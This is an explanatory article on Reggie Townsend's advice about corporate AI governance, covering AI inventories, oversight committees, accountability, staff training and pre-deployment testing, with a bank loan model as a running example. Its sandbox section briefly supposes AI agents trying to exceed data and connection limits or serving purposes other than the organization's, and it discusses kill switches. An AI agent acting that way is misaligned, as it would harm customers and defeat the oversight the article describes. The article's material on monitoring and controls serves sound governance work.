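# Reggie Townsend's advice on corporate AI governance and organizational readiness

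## Who Reggie Townsend is and what he means by AI governance

AI governance is the set of rules, roles, processes and habits by which an organization decides how to use artificial intelligence and who is responsible for the results. Even a company that builds no AI needs it, because suppliers add AI to the software it buys and employees start using AI tools without asking. Reggie Townsend, who speaks and writes often on the subject, is vice president of AI ethics, governance and social impact at SAS. SAS is an American company that has sold data-analysis software for fifty years and now calls itself a data and AI company. Townsend talks mostly to executives, and mostly about what to do inside their own organizations.

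Townsend worked at Motorola, IBM and Sun Microsystems before joining SAS about eleven years ago, according to The Bridgecast, a podcast on business technology. By 2022 he was running SAS's Data Ethics Practice, the team that tries to foresee harm from the company's products. In an interview for SiliconANGLE's *How SAS champions responsible AI with ethical, transparent innovation* (2025), he said his oversight work covered "everything from what we buy to what we sell" in AI. His role has since grown to include advising customers and working on standards, regulation and accessibility.

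In April 2022 the US Department of Commerce named Townsend to the first National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* lists him alongside people from Google, Microsoft, several universities and a trade-union institute. Biographies disagree about whether he still serves. AI Magazine (2026) described him as a member in February, as does one of SAS's own web pages. According to The Bridgecast, he "previously served", and his newer SAS biography also puts the work in the past. SAS announced at the time that members served three-year terms, with a second term possible at the commerce secretary's discretion, so his first would have run out in 2025. The committee's official page, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, doesn't list current members, so "former member"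 is the safer description.

Townsend still sits on the board of EqualAI, a nonprofit that works to reduce unconscious bias in AI. WRAL TechWire reported that SAS became a corporate partner of EqualAI when he joined the board. EqualAI's Miriam Vogel chaired the advisory committee.

### What SAS sells

SAS has a commercial interest in nearly everything Townsend recommends. SAS's *AI governance software you can trust* lists its products: Viya, a platform for building and monitoring models; AI Governance Manager, for controlling model risks and keeping records for auditors; and AI Navigator, for listing all the AI an organization has. SAS also has an advisory group that helps customers design their governance and an online questionnaire that scores a company's progress.

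Navigator is the newest of these. SAS (2026) announced its release on October 5, and customers get the first six months free (Bannier, 2026, *SAS tames AI chaos*). A company can use it to list its models, its AI agents (systems that act on someone's behalf with some independence) and the specific purposes for which it uses AI, such as answering customers' questions. SAS also markets it as a remedy for shadow AI, the tools that employees use without the company's knowledge or approval.

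Townsend's advice closely matches what SAS sells. He tells leaders that they must see where AI runs in their organization, and SAS sells software for taking that inventory. Robb (2026) reported in *SAS Launches AI Governance Tools to Tame Agentic AI in the Enterprise* that Townsend was also introducing Navigator when he called governance a "growth driver" at the company's conference in April 2026. This commercial interest does not make his advice wrong, and running AI oversight inside a software company has given him experience that most commentators lack. But his claims about the financial return on governance need support from people who do not sell governance tools.

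Townsend told Singh in *The greatest risk with Gen AI isn’t the tech, its misplaced trust* that SAS does not train generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code and can answer the same request differently each time. He added that harms from generative AI are more likely to start with the large underlying models, which other companies build. That seems right for invented facts, but less obviously so for decisions about credit or insurance, where the bias may well be in the records of SAS's customer. Townsend does accept that SAS must find and reduce risks at its own point in the chain.

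In an interview with CIO&Leader, *AI Governance Is Not a Policy Exercise. It Is a Leadership Test*, Townsend said it would be hard to find any organization that has fully put responsible AI into practice. He said his employer, SAS, was still working on it.

### Why he talks about governance and not ethics

Townsend has "ethics" in his job title, but he tries to steer executives away from the word. He gave CIO&Leader several reasons. One is that an organization's ethical questions depend on what it does, so a universal approach breaks down quickly. A hospital has to ask whether patients consented to the use of their data, while a maker of consumer games may have much less to worry about there. Another is that "no one sees themselves as unethical", which he called "almost a showstopper". Executives take a question about ethics as an accusation and defend the company, whereas asking who approved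 a system and who checks it gives them something to discuss.

His remaining reason is that some unethical things are legal and some ethical things are illegal. A lender may be legally free to push an expensive loan on people who will struggle to repay it, but it still has to decide whether to do so. Townsend ties this to risk tolerance, the amount and kind of risk an organization has decided to accept, which it can't get from a statute.

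If every organization works out its own ethics, good governance guarantees only that it makes decisions in an orderly way. A lender with a diligent committee and complete records could still have a policy of treating poor applicants harshly. Townsend does not really accept that conclusion, because he also told Singh that SAS has a "duty to care", which means doing right for the sake of humanity whether or not it brings in revenue. That duty is universal, which is hard to reconcile with the view that ethics vary with the business.

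In practice, he relies on written principles for the ethical content of AI governance. SAS adopted its own in 2022, and its *Responsible Innovation* lists six: human centricity, inclusivity, accountability, transparency, robustness, and privacy and security. Townsend said in BigDATAwire's 2023 report *Reggie Townsend Unpacks the SAS Approach to Responsible AI* that much of the language is common to other organizations, and he wanted customers to write their own principles and work out why they held them.

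### Governance as scaled judgment

Townsend defines AI governance as how an organization scales its judgment when it uses AI. He explained it most fully in an April 2026 post on culture for SAS.

The argument starts from a loop in which people's values shape the systems they build, the systems repeat those values automatically, and the repetition eventually shapes what people regard as normal. AI strengthens this loop because it takes over small decisions in many places at once, such as in producing a score, a summary or a draft, sometimes inside products from outside suppliers. Each decision looks harmless, but together they can change how the organization decides things without anyone having chosen that change.

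For Townsend, judgment is what people need when values compete and no answer is plainly right. He grants that AI is good at optimizing but denies that it can replace people in those cases. He also thinks that scale matters. An employee who gets three different answers from a chatbot can pick the best one and move on. An organization can't rely on that approach, because if the same variation runs through a whole bank or government agency, similar people get different treatment. It needs a way to apply its considered judgment in thousands of cases that no senior person will see.

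This requires leaders to know where AI is in use, what it costs, whether it is drifting (moving away from its tested performance or intended purpose) and who is accountable for it. Townsend's rough test of accountability is whether the team owns the outcome or blames the tool when something goes wrong. He also wants governance to be convenient, because he thinks people will go around anything that feels added on to their work. He makes the separate claim that governance speeds up innovation, which is harder to establish.

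"Scaling judgment" is a good phrase, but a process that spreads sound judgment through a company will spread poor judgment just as efficiently. Townsend included the necessary condition when he told CIO&Leader that "if we know the right things to do", the organization should build them into its processes. With a new technology, knowing the right things to do is often the hard part, which is a reason to treat early rules as provisional.

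The definition also helps separate AI governance from two older practices that large companies tend to have. Data governance covers the quality, security and origin of data. Model risk management, a familiar discipline in banks, involves checking that statistical models are sound and limiting the damage when they are wrong. In SAS's *Understanding AI governance* (2024), Kristi Boyd, who works on Townsend's team, compared the three to running a restaurant. Data governance is managing the ingredients, model governance is making the menu, and AI governance is running the whole place, including hiring and deciding what sort of restaurant it should be.

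A bank that wants AI to help decide loans shows the difference. Its data team can confirm that applicants' income records are accurate and lawfully held, and its model specialists can confirm that the score predicts who will repay. Even if both do their work perfectly, the bank must still decide whether to let a score influence this decision at all, what it owes applicants it rejects because of the score, and which executive will answer for the result. Townsend calls AI governance "distinct" from the older practices, while Boyd treats them as parts of it. The choice of word matters little to the bank, provided someone is responsible for answering the remaining questions.

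### "Trustworthy" and "responsible"

Townsend prefers the term "trustworthy AI", and his objection to "responsible AI" resembles his objection to "ethics". "No one is going to sign up for irresponsible", he said on The Bridgecast. The word divides people before they have discussed anything, and it brings in quarrels about doom and hostility to technology. With "trustworthy", a business can investigate whether customers and employees will rely on the system. The podcast's producers add that the European Union, the United Nations and the last two US administrations have all tended to favour the term.

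The preference is recent and incomplete. Townsend spoke of "responsible AI" himself in 2023, and SAS still uses both words.

The newer term, "trustworthy", can mislead too, because people can trust AI that doesn't deserve it. When Singh raised the finding that organizations trust generative AI more than older, better-understood kinds, Townsend agreed that a human-like interface encourages trust. "Trustworthy" is useful only if it means that people have good reason to rely on the AI, and a friendlier chatbot doesn't give them one. Testing, records and someone who answers for mistakes do. Townsend told Singh he hopes people will eventually drop the adjective and just say "AI", with the trust built in.

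### The four pillars, in a bank

SAS divides AI governance into four pillars, which it also calls the QUAD: oversight, compliance, operations and culture. The labels vary slightly. AI Magazine (2024) calls two of them "controls" and "platform", and The Bridgecast calls compliance "regulations". The meaning of operations also depends on the audience. SAS uses it to mean developing products that suit the market and the rest of the SAS range when describing its own governance, but Townsend uses it to mean how work gets done when advising other companies. The second sense is more useful for anyone who does not sell software.

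Suppose the bank's loan officers now read each application and decide whether to approve it. The bank wants a model to score applicants and recommend whether to approve them.

Oversight determines who has the authority to approve a use of AI. Townsend wants executives from different functions to share that authority, so the bank's heads of lending, risk, legal affairs and technology would consider the proposal together. The head of legal affairs might foresee a complaint the bank couldn't answer, even if the head of lending expects faster decisions. According to SAS's *AI Governance*, such a group reviews the risks, confirms that the use makes sense and escalates serious concerns. The bank should also ask who is most vulnerable if the system gets it wrong, as Townsend does about loan decisions in general. He told SiliconANGLE that SAS advises its customers but they make the final decision.

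Compliance covers the law and the bank's own limits. The bank must follow the rules on lending discrimination and personal data, then decide what it will refuse to do even where the law allows it, such as scoring people on shopping data it has bought. Under this pillar, as SAS describes it, people also monitor and audit systems, and find what needs fixing before a system reaches the public.

Townsend sees many companies stumbling in operations. He told CIO&Leader that a business of any size, if it is more than about five years old, cannot simply take its current way of working and "AI-ify it". The bank's income records may sit in an old system that the model cannot read. Someone has to decide whether an officer sees the score before or after forming a view, what happens when the score and the officer's view differ, and where a rejected applicant can appeal. Earlier spending also matters.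 Townsend said SAS had just overhauled its own financial system at great expense, so it had to think hard about whether to add AI to it at all.

Culture, the pillar he thinks companies most often overlook, is how people behave once the system is in place. Loan officers who expect the model to replace them may ignore it or quietly work around it. Others may approve whatever it recommends because that is quicker than explaining why they disagree. Townsend advises leaders to train people and be honest with them, including about whether jobs will be lost and what their options are if so.

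SAS calls the pillars interdependent, and the bank example illustrates this. The oversight group might require an officer to review every refusal, and compliance might write that into policy. But if operations gives each officer only a few minutes per file, and managers praise whoever clears the most files, the model will in practice make the decisions. In a 2026 SAS release, Townsend warned that human oversight "cannot be a ceremonial checkpoint" at the end of an automated process. He wants people involved from the design stage onward, which he calls having a "human in the lead".

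## Taking stock, assigning oversight and preparing staff

### Listing the AI in use

A company has to know what AI it has before it can govern any of it. At a SAS conference in May 2025, Townsend told reporters that he had received requests from two employees within two hours, according to ITPro's *Public trust has become the new currency for AI innovation*. One wanted to use ChatGPT to plan customer accounts, and the other to use DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, in an internal workflow. Two requests a day over 20 working days make 40 a month, and Townsend pointed out that these would be only the uses the company knew about.

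He extrapolated from one busy day to a month, so the figure of 40 is only an illustration. The uses nobody asks about are a bigger worry. Robb (2025), in *Ethical AI 'Begins With Responsible Innovators and AI Governance,' Says SAS Exec*, reported Townsend's figures from the same event, which were that 58% of employees regularly use generative AI and 60% of those do so without the company's involvement. That is about 35% of all employees. Robb gives no source for either number, and "without company involvement" could cover anything from pasting customer records into a public chatbot to asking one for a synonym. The figures are a good reason to look for shadow AI, but they don't measure how much risk it poses.

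Asking employees won't uncover all the AI an organization uses. Townsend also told the conference that every large American organization is either buying AI or acquiring it unknowingly through updates to products it already has. Someone therefore has to ask suppliers regularly whether their products include AI, because an update may have added it since the last check.

EqualAI's *AI Governance Playbook for Boards* recommends that companies record both authorized and unauthorized uses of AI in every department, then rank them by risk. Uses that help decide who gets a job, a loan, housing or medical care belong near the top. Townsend sits on EqualAI's board, so it is unsurprising that the playbook agrees with his advice. The playbook also cites a 2025 survey by the National Association of Corporate Directors in which only 23% of boards had audited where their company used AI. The share of companies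 with an inventory could well be higher, since some managers will have made lists that their directors never asked for.

SAS's AI Navigator holds such a list, organized by use case. Each entry links a business purpose to the model or agent behind it, its owner and the policies that apply. The software flags missing documents, keeps an audit trail and shows employees which tools the company has approved or prohibited. Lagonsin (2026), in *SAS launches AI Navigator for enterprise governance*, gives the example of a customer service chatbot, where a company could govern both the chatbot's purpose and the underlying model, such as Claude. Customers can also load ready-made questions and risk classifications from outside firms, so they do not have to write every policy themselves. Erasmus University Medical Centre in the Netherlands tested the product early, and one of its physicians called it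 "a promising foundation", which is encouraging but does not yet demonstrate results.

SAS also advertises "shadow AI detection" but doesn't explain how the software would find a tool that nobody has registered. Most of the features it lists organize information that people or other systems supply. The software would probably miss an employee's use of a personal chatbot account on a phone, and the company will learn about it only if the employee feels safe mentioning it.

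Townsend's remark, reported by ITPro, that he has "zero desire" to know about every single use of AI in the company is in some tension with the "complete AI inventory" that SAS promises. The two are compatible if the inventory lists each purpose AI is used for, rather than each time someone uses it. For example, "drafting account plans with ChatGPT" would need one entry and one rule, however many salespeople do it.

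Townsend has warned that the biggest risk to a governance programme is a tool so complex that no one uses it. If the bank from the earlier example made its loan officers answer forty questions before they could register a document summarizer, they would stop registering tools. The inventory would look complete, and the bank would discover the summarizer only when a customer's records turned up somewhere they shouldn't be.

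### Scoring governance maturity

Governance maturity is how far an organization's AI governance has developed, and companies usually score it with a questionnaire. SAS launched its version, the AI Governance Map, in May 2025. The organization answers online questions about each of the four pillars. SAS compares the answers with those of industry peers, then returns a report and a plan of next steps, with recommendations drawn from more than 700 possible actions.

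A bank could use the results as an agenda for its first few meetings. If it scores well on compliance and badly on culture, for instance, it could start with culture. The score itself is less reliable, because whoever fills in the questionnaire can report only what they know. A compliance chief who has never heard of the loan officers' chatbots will rate the bank too highly. SAS's announcement doesn't explain who the peers are or how it weighs the answers, and a bank can be ahead of its peers and still be badly governed. SAS also has a reason to find gaps that its products fill, and it tells respondents that it may use their data to follow up with them.

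The bank could reduce these problems by asking its internal auditors to find evidence for each answer, such as the minutes of a meeting or the record of a test, rather than relying on executives' impressions. BizTechReports' *Many Large Organizations Are Overestimating Their Responsible AI Maturity* describes a 2021 survey by the consulting firm BCG of senior executives at more than 1,000 large organizations. BCG placed 21% of the organizations in its top stage of maturity. Among organizations that reported using AI at scale, fewer than half had a fully mature programme for responsible AI. BCG also sells advice, but its warning that organizations overrate themselves applies to any self-assessment questionnaire.

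Two newer surveys show roughly how far companies have got. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) is based on answers from more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories, collected in spring 2024 by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance specialists. In that survey, 77% said their organizations were working on AI governance and 39% had a committee for it. About 47% called it a top-five strategic priority, though Townsend gave the figure as 42% when he cited the report.

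For *A Shifting Paradigm* (2026), the networking company Cisco surveyed more than 5,200 technology and security professionals with privacy duties in 12 countries in September 2025. Three in four said their organization had an AI governance committee, but only 12% described theirs as mature and proactive. The two surveys asked different kinds of people in different places, so the difference between 39% and 75% can't be read as growth. The 12% figure is more informative, since people seldom have a motive to criticize their own employer's committee. It fits Townsend's remark that few organizations, if any, have fully put responsible AI into practice.

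Companies that use more AI report better governance. The American Arbitration Association's *Building AI Governance Discipline Before You Need It* draws on a survey of 500 senior legal and executive leaders in the United States and Canada. Heavy users of AI were more likely to report enforceable rules and evidence of compliance. The IAPP survey shows a similar pattern. Neither survey can show whether good governance lets companies use more AI or heavy use forces them to build it.

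Maturity scoring goes wrong when the bank treats the score as the goal. Policies are easier to measure with a questionnaire than behaviour is, so the bank can raise its score by writing more policies while its loan officers work exactly as before.

### Setting up the oversight committee

Townsend wants the chief information officer to sit on the cross-functional oversight committee. On The Bridgecast, he listed three questions for oversight: where accountability lies, who monitors AI's decisions, and how fast the organization should let change happen. At SAS, the oversight function advises leadership on opportunities involving AI in sales, consulting, product development and procurement.

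Townsend sees a financial benefit in having one group look across all departments. He told CIO&Leader that a marketing team may develop something finance or facilities could also use, which saves the second department from bringing in a new supplier or paying additional usage charges. That seems right, within limits. If the bank's loan team has a tool that reads payslips, the mortgage team can probably use it too. But the fraud team might want to use it to flag unusual payslips as suspicious, a new purpose that would harm different people when the tool fails. The committee should let departments share the tool but review each purpose separately.

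SAS does not appear to have said publicly who sits on its own committee, whether the committee can stop a project, or how many projects it has refused. SAS says the committee "advises leadership", which suggests that someone else makes the final decision. Since SAS now coaches customers on forming these committees, they could reasonably ask for those details.

Mastercard, the payments company, has been somewhat more open. According to a case study published by Fuelle and Sentinella, a central team screens AI projects as part of the company's ordinary risk management and sends anything potentially high-risk to an AI and Data Council. Senior leaders from several functions sit on the council, and the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer co-chair it. The case study gives no count of refusals either.

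Many committees are less mixed than Townsend recommends. In Cisco's survey, 57% of committees included someone from IT and 42% someone from cybersecurity, but only 35% included anyone from legal, risk or compliance, and 21% anyone from human resources. A committee of technologists at the bank could confirm that a scoring model works without asking how the bank would defend it to a rejected applicant.

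*Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) is the most detailed study of such committees. Between July and September 2023, the researchers interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. They chose practitioners over executives and marketing staff, who might know the official process without having been through it. Eight of the 17 worked in organizations with a review board, and the boards varied widely.

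| Sector | What the board reviews | Power to decide | How it measures success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Uses selected by risk | None | Not specified |
| Technology | Documentation | None | Not yet determined |
| Health | Everything | Majority vote | Approvals; problems caught before deployment |
| Health | Documentation | Unanimous vote | Not yet determined |
| Health | Everything | Co-chairs decide | Registered tools; reviews and their outcomes |
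| Health | Whatever developers submit | None | Not specified |
| Finance | Everything, in depth according to risk | Consensus | Overdue findings |
| Finance | Everything, in depth according to risk | Consensus | Absence of public failures |

Three of the eight boards could not stop a project. Six interviewees called enforcement a challenge, especially where the board lacked the power to decide whether a project went ahead. SAS leaves open whether its own committee has a veto, and these findings, the best available evidence on the question, favour giving it one.

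The interviews support other parts of Townsend's advice. Ten people said that AI governance works best when it is built into existing processes, and six named support from leaders as helpful. One said, in effect, that if your boss cares, you care. But 13 of the 17 interviewees described a tension between responsible AI and profit. Seven said their colleagues saw governance as losing money because it slowed development, whereas Townsend maintains that it speeds up innovation.

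Approval speed depends partly on how the review process is designed. A finance interviewee said that low-risk approvals could be nearly instant and complex ones took between two weeks and a month. In one health organization, approval could take more than a year if the tool would run alongside electronic patient records. Long reviews may be right for software that affects patients, but if the bank applied the same process to a tool for summarizing meetings, its employees would use the tool without asking, and the review would increase shadow AI.

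Hadley and colleagues concluded that review boards were among the more effective approaches they had heard about. That judgment rests on practitioners' experience, because nobody they interviewed could give a clear threshold for success. One person suggested a strong brand and not being sued. But avoiding disaster doesn't prove that a board works, since a useless board could have the same record through luck. Fuelle and Sentinella found that organizations with a committee were less likely to report an unclear mandate or a board of directors that didn't understand AI. They found no such difference for tight budgets or for a lack of ways to measure governance. The research makes a committee look sensible but doesn't show that it reduces harm.

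### Deciding who answers for the results

A committee can approve a use of AI, but one person should be accountable for what happens afterwards. Four of the organizations that Hadley and colleagues studied gave an individual the authority to approve algorithms. Interviewees liked the speed and the clear chain of command, but worried that one person would have too much work, too little breadth or a conflict of interest, and would eventually leave. Three of those four organizations also had a board. It is reasonable for most large companies to have both a mixed group that reviews each use and a named executive who is accountable for it. A small company may have to rely on the executive alone.

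Townsend's test is whether a team owns the outcome, which matters in practice when, for example, a bank wrongly rejects a loan applicant and the applicant complains. If the head of lending owns the outcome, that person finds the file, explains the mistake, corrects it and checks whether other applicants were affected. If nobody owns it, the loan officer points to the model's score, the data scientists point to faulty income records and the software supplier points to its contract. All three may be telling the truth, but the applicant still doesn't get a loan or an explanation.

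The bank needs to agree on the supplier's responsibilities before it signs the contract. In Cisco's survey, 81% of organizations said their generative AI providers were transparent about data practices, but only 55% required contract terms on data ownership, responsibility and liability.

Townsend contrasts his standard, "human in the lead", with "human in the loop", the common term for having a person check an automated system's output. In SAS's *For agentic AI ROI, invest in human judgment*, he applies his standard especially to decisions that involve ambiguity, risk or real consequences. For the bank, this would mean that lending executives choose before launch which applications the model may never decide alone, and that an officer can overrule the score without falling behind on targets.

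According to Lagonsin, SAS's research with the analyst firm IDC found that employees often override AI recommendations they can't understand or explain. An officer who overrules a score for this reason may have no better view of the applicant than the model does. The bank should therefore record why officers overrule the model. If most of them say they couldn't see the reason for the score, the bank needs to explain scores more clearly rather than add more human review.

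AI agents make ownership harder to trace. In Workday's *How to Build Culture, Trust, and Ethics Into AI Systems*, Townsend asks whether an agent should be able to delegate to other agents and who is responsible for the outcome if it does. He leaves the question open, but his own test suggests an answer. The bank's agent might ask a supplier's agent to confirm an applicant's employment, and the supplier's agent might then get the record of someone with the same name from another service. The head of lending should answer to the applicant, because the bank chose to let its agent delegate. The bank can pursue the supplier separately.

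That answer works only if the bank can reconstruct what happened. It would have to limit which outside agents its own agents may call and keep a record of every handover. In CIO&Leader, Townsend poses questions for leaders that address the same concerns: what data the agents can reach, whether they can go outside the organization and what they bring back.

When accountability fails, it is usually because the person named in the register has changed jobs or never had the power to switch the system off. One of Hadley's interviewees similarly said that staff hired to lead responsible AI fail if they have a grand vision but no budget or real authority.

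### Preparing staff

Townsend told CIO&Leader that "something like 70%" of employees who deal with AI do so without adequate training. He gave no source, and the wording suggests an estimate. His argument, which doesn't depend on the exact figure, is that people who work things out for themselves may become more productive individually, but the organization gains less when everyone has invented a different method.

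SAS has responded by writing what it calls "plays", guides to using AI responsibly in a particular job. They cover how a developer might bring AI into the development cycle, a marketer might generate content, and human resources might use AI in recruiting. This is a better idea than a general course. Ten of the 17 people Hadley and colleagues interviewed thought training would be useful, but some called existing training superficial, and four expected employees to resist training that wasn't directly relevant to their work. Only one interviewee knew of training under development at their own organization, although the interviews took place in 2023.

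Executives need the training too. Jay Upchurch, SAS's chief information officer, argues in the SAS release that leaders who don't set clear expectations and follow them personally should not be surprised when shadow AI spreads.

Training won't achieve much if employees think they are preparing their own replacement. Townsend told Workday that when leaders announce an AI project, employees often hear only that they will lose their jobs. His advice to be honest about job losses is hardest to follow when the bank doesn't yet know how many loan officers it will need. If the bank made a reassuring promise and broke it a year later, it would lose the staff's cooperation on every later project. It would do better to admit that it doesn't know yet and give a date when it will decide.

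The accuracy of the inventory also depends on honesty. Townsend asks whether a company should reward people who can suddenly do two or three times as much work with more flexibility, or just demand more output. Employees will have thought about that already. If a loan officer expects to be laid off or given twice the caseload for admitting that a chatbot writes half their reports, they have good reason to keep quiet.

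Involving employees in the rollout gives them a reason to speak up. TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, lets any employee join a team that tests AI systems for weaknesses before release, according to its case study in Fuelle and Sentinella's report. The company believes this also builds support for the tools. At the bank, loan officers would know that a seasonal worker's payslips look alarming in February and healthy in August, which a model's developers could easily miss. But consultation fails if it begins after the bank has signed the contract and fixed the launch date, because employees can see that nothing they say will change the system.

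Townsend also warned about the long-term effects of hiring fewer junior employees. On The Bridgecast, he said senior employees who use AI heavily can now produce so much that hiring beginners seems unnecessary. "What happens when those senior people leave?" he asked. Their knowledge of the organization goes with them, and nobody has been learning to take over. He offered no data for this, and a company can avoid the problem for a while by recruiting experienced people from its rivals, until those rivals have cut their junior hiring too.

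The warning conflicts with his advice in the same podcast to start with repetitive, laborious tasks and build on early successes. Beginners often learn the trade by doing those tasks. A junior loan officer who has never worked through a few hundred ordinary applications will struggle to recognize the unusual one that the model got wrong, and "human in the lead" depends on people who can. A bank that automates routine files should still have its trainees decide some of them before seeing the model's score, even though that is slower.

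## Reviewing, testing and documenting an AI use before deployment

### Three questions and a written purpose

Once the bank has a committee and an owner for its loan model, they need a specific proposal to judge. Townsend would have them begin with three questions: for what purpose, to what end, and for whom might it fail? He told CIO&Leader that the first is about why the organization is doing this, the second is about how far it will go and what counts as success, and the third is about who could be worse off.

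Suppose a bank's head of lending wants a model whose purpose is to cut the wait for personal loans under €20,000 from six days to two without increasing defaults. The end is a score that advises a loan officer, who still makes every decision, and the bank rules out using the score to set interest rates. The model might fail seasonal workers, recent immigrants with short credit histories and anyone who struggles with the online form.

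Townsend described a small version of that last problem in a blog post for SAS. He had paid to use a London gym with automated entry but couldn't get in, and the worker who answered the intercom lacked the authority to help. The bank would make the same mistake if a rejected applicant could reach only an employee with no power to reopen the file.

The answers give the bank its statement of intended use, which Townsend wants in place from the start so that people can later tell when the model departs from it. They don't establish how much harm is acceptable. Townsend says leaders should rethink the project or reduce the impact if it introduces harm at any level. Taken literally, that would stop all lending, because every lending rule turns away somebody who would have repaid. The committee therefore has to set limits in advance, such as the highest default rate it will accept and the largest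 gap in wrongful refusals between groups of applicants.

Townsend wants the pre-deployment review to cover the use case as well as the model. In a July 2026 podcast interview, transcribed in StationLM's *Reggie Townsend* (2026), he said the same model could help decide loans, sort insurance claims and screen CVs, with different risks and value in each use. He called auditing models necessary but insufficient.

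### Choosing the first project

On The Bridgecast, Townsend advised starting with repeatable, laborious tasks rather than trying to "solve for cancer," and expanding from there.

By that standard, the loan model is a poor first project. Deciding loans is repetitive, but a mistake can leave someone unable to repair their home or buy a car they need for work. The bank would do better to start with software that spots missing documents in an application. If it wrongly asks for a payslip that is already in the file, the applicant is annoyed, but an officer can fix the mistake in a minute. Repetitive tasks are easier to automate and measure, but the software can also repeat the same error many times, so the bank should also check whether someone will notice a mistake quickly and be able to undo it.

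Townsend also warns against "human substitution bias", his term for assuming that technology is as good as a person at any task. He told CIO&Leader that AI has to produce something better than or different from what the organization already does, and "otherwise, keep doing what you're doing". For example, a bank doesn't need a scoring model if its officers take six days to decide on a loan because they spend five of them waiting for a credit bureau's report.

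### Checking data and costs

Reviewers then check whether the bank has suitable data for the model and can afford to run it. Old income records may be incomplete, or the bank may have collected them for a purpose that doesn't cover training a model. The bank also has to decide who handles applications when the system is down.

Costs are harder to predict with generative AI than with a conventional scoring model. Suppliers usually charge by the token, a chunk of text about the length of a short word, so the bill rises with how much text the system reads and writes. If an application takes 30,000 tokens and the supplier charges €3 per million, 10,000 applications cost €900. An agent that rereads each file ten times would push the bill towards €9,000 for the same applications. Townsend stresses that these costs are variable, which finance departments dislike because variable costs are hard to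 plan around. His interviewer said executives had told her of annual AI budgets that ran out in three months.

Townsend recommends estimating each project's token use before approving it, then ranking projects by what they return. The bank should also include the cost of staff time for reviews and corrections, which may well be more than the cost of the tokens.

### The EU AI Act as an internal standard

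Townsend advises companies that work in more than one country to meet a high standard everywhere, and he usually names the EU AI Act as the standard. He told Workday that this simplifies operations, and he told Singh that a company ready for the strictest rules is better prepared for whatever comes next.

The Act sorts AI by risk. Credit scoring that can deny someone a loan is high-risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the start of the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected. The obligations for high-risk AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the delay but still had to start telling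 customers about chatbots in August 2026.

Systems that reach the EU market before December 2027 fall under the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A bank could therefore avoid the requirements by launching early and making no substantial changes, but this would be a bad reason to delay repairing a model that had begun to produce inaccurate assessments of people. Townsend told his podcast interviewer that companies should use the extra time to continue preparing, and that those that hadn't started had better start.

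His advice is hard to follow in practice because much of the standard doesn't exist yet. Companies that follow the EU's harmonised technical standards are presumed to comply with the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment merely bought time.

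A bank that lends in Europe would be sensible to adopt the Act's high-risk requirements now, because rebuilding a system in 2027 would cost more than designing it properly in 2026. A bank that lends only in the United States can use them as a checklist, since they cover things it should want anyway, such as sound data, records and human oversight. It would still have to comply with American lending law. Neither bank should apply the high-risk rules to a tool that summarizes meetings, since the Act doesn't require it.

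### Baseline, robustness and sandbox

Townsend told CIO&Leader that testing should begin with a record of how the work is done today. In his marketing example, a company would measure its current process, compare the AI with it and decide whether the gain justified the effort. The bank would record how long decisions take, how many borrowers default, how often officers reverse a refusal on appeal, and how often two officers disagree on the same file. Without the last figure, the bank might reject the model for an inconsistency that its own staff already show.

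The bank knows which borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it refused would have. A model trained on past loans can therefore look accurate even though its training data includes very little about the kind of applicants officers used to turn away. One remedy is to approve a small random sample of borderline applicants and track whether they repay. The committee should budget for this as part of the test.

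Townsend also wants adequate testing for robustness before the AI reaches any customer. A robust system still behaves sensibly when its inputs are unusual or wrong. The bank's testers could delete a payslip, enter a monthly salary as an annual one, or change the spelling of an applicant's street. In the first two cases, the system should flag the application for review instead of producing a confident score. In the third, the score should barely change. The testers should also try applications from a recession year.

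The sandbox is a limited trial with a small, chosen group of users, to find out whether the AI does what the bank intended. Townsend distinguishes this from the looser experimenting that technology departments do to learn what is possible. The bank might first have four officers decide applications as usual while the model scores the same files without showing them the scores. If the results hold up, the officers could begin to see the scores. By comparing the trial with the baseline, the bank will quickly learn whether decisions are faster. Defaults may take a year or more to appear, so a successful eight-week trial can justify a gradual launch but can't prove that the model picks good borrowers.

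Agents need a stricter sandbox because they can act as well as make recommendations. To test for Townsend's concerns about an agent's data and outside contacts, the bank can give the agent invented customer records, block every outside connection except those the agent needs, and check the logs for attempts to exceed these limits. Townsend also asks whether agents serve the organization's purpose or "something else". Testers can judge this only if someone has written the purpose down.

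The bank should also practise switching the agent off. In June and July 2026, FT Longitude surveyed 300 banking executives in 31 countries, in research sponsored by SAS and Microsoft (EconoTimes, *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance*, 2026). *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reported that 42% of banks in the survey had no defined "kill switch" for AI that crosses preset limits. The sponsors sell tools for this problem, but the finding is still worrying because 41% of the respondents said their banks already used agents. When asked how anyone could supervise 10,000 automated processes, Townsend answered that a company should work out how to govern them or stop until it can.

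### Generative AI in mission-critical work

When a company wants to use generative AI in a mission-critical workflow, Townsend first questions whether it should, because such systems are unpredictable and sometimes invent things. "Do you want 95% accuracy or close to 100%?" he asked in CIO&Leader, adding that most chief information officers would say they need 100%. He prefers conventional predictive models for this work and generative AI where the business can tolerate some error.

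Townsend's 95% figure is an illustration, not a measured rate. A system with 95% accuracy would make 500 errors in 10,000 loan decisions, and one with 99% accuracy would still make 100.

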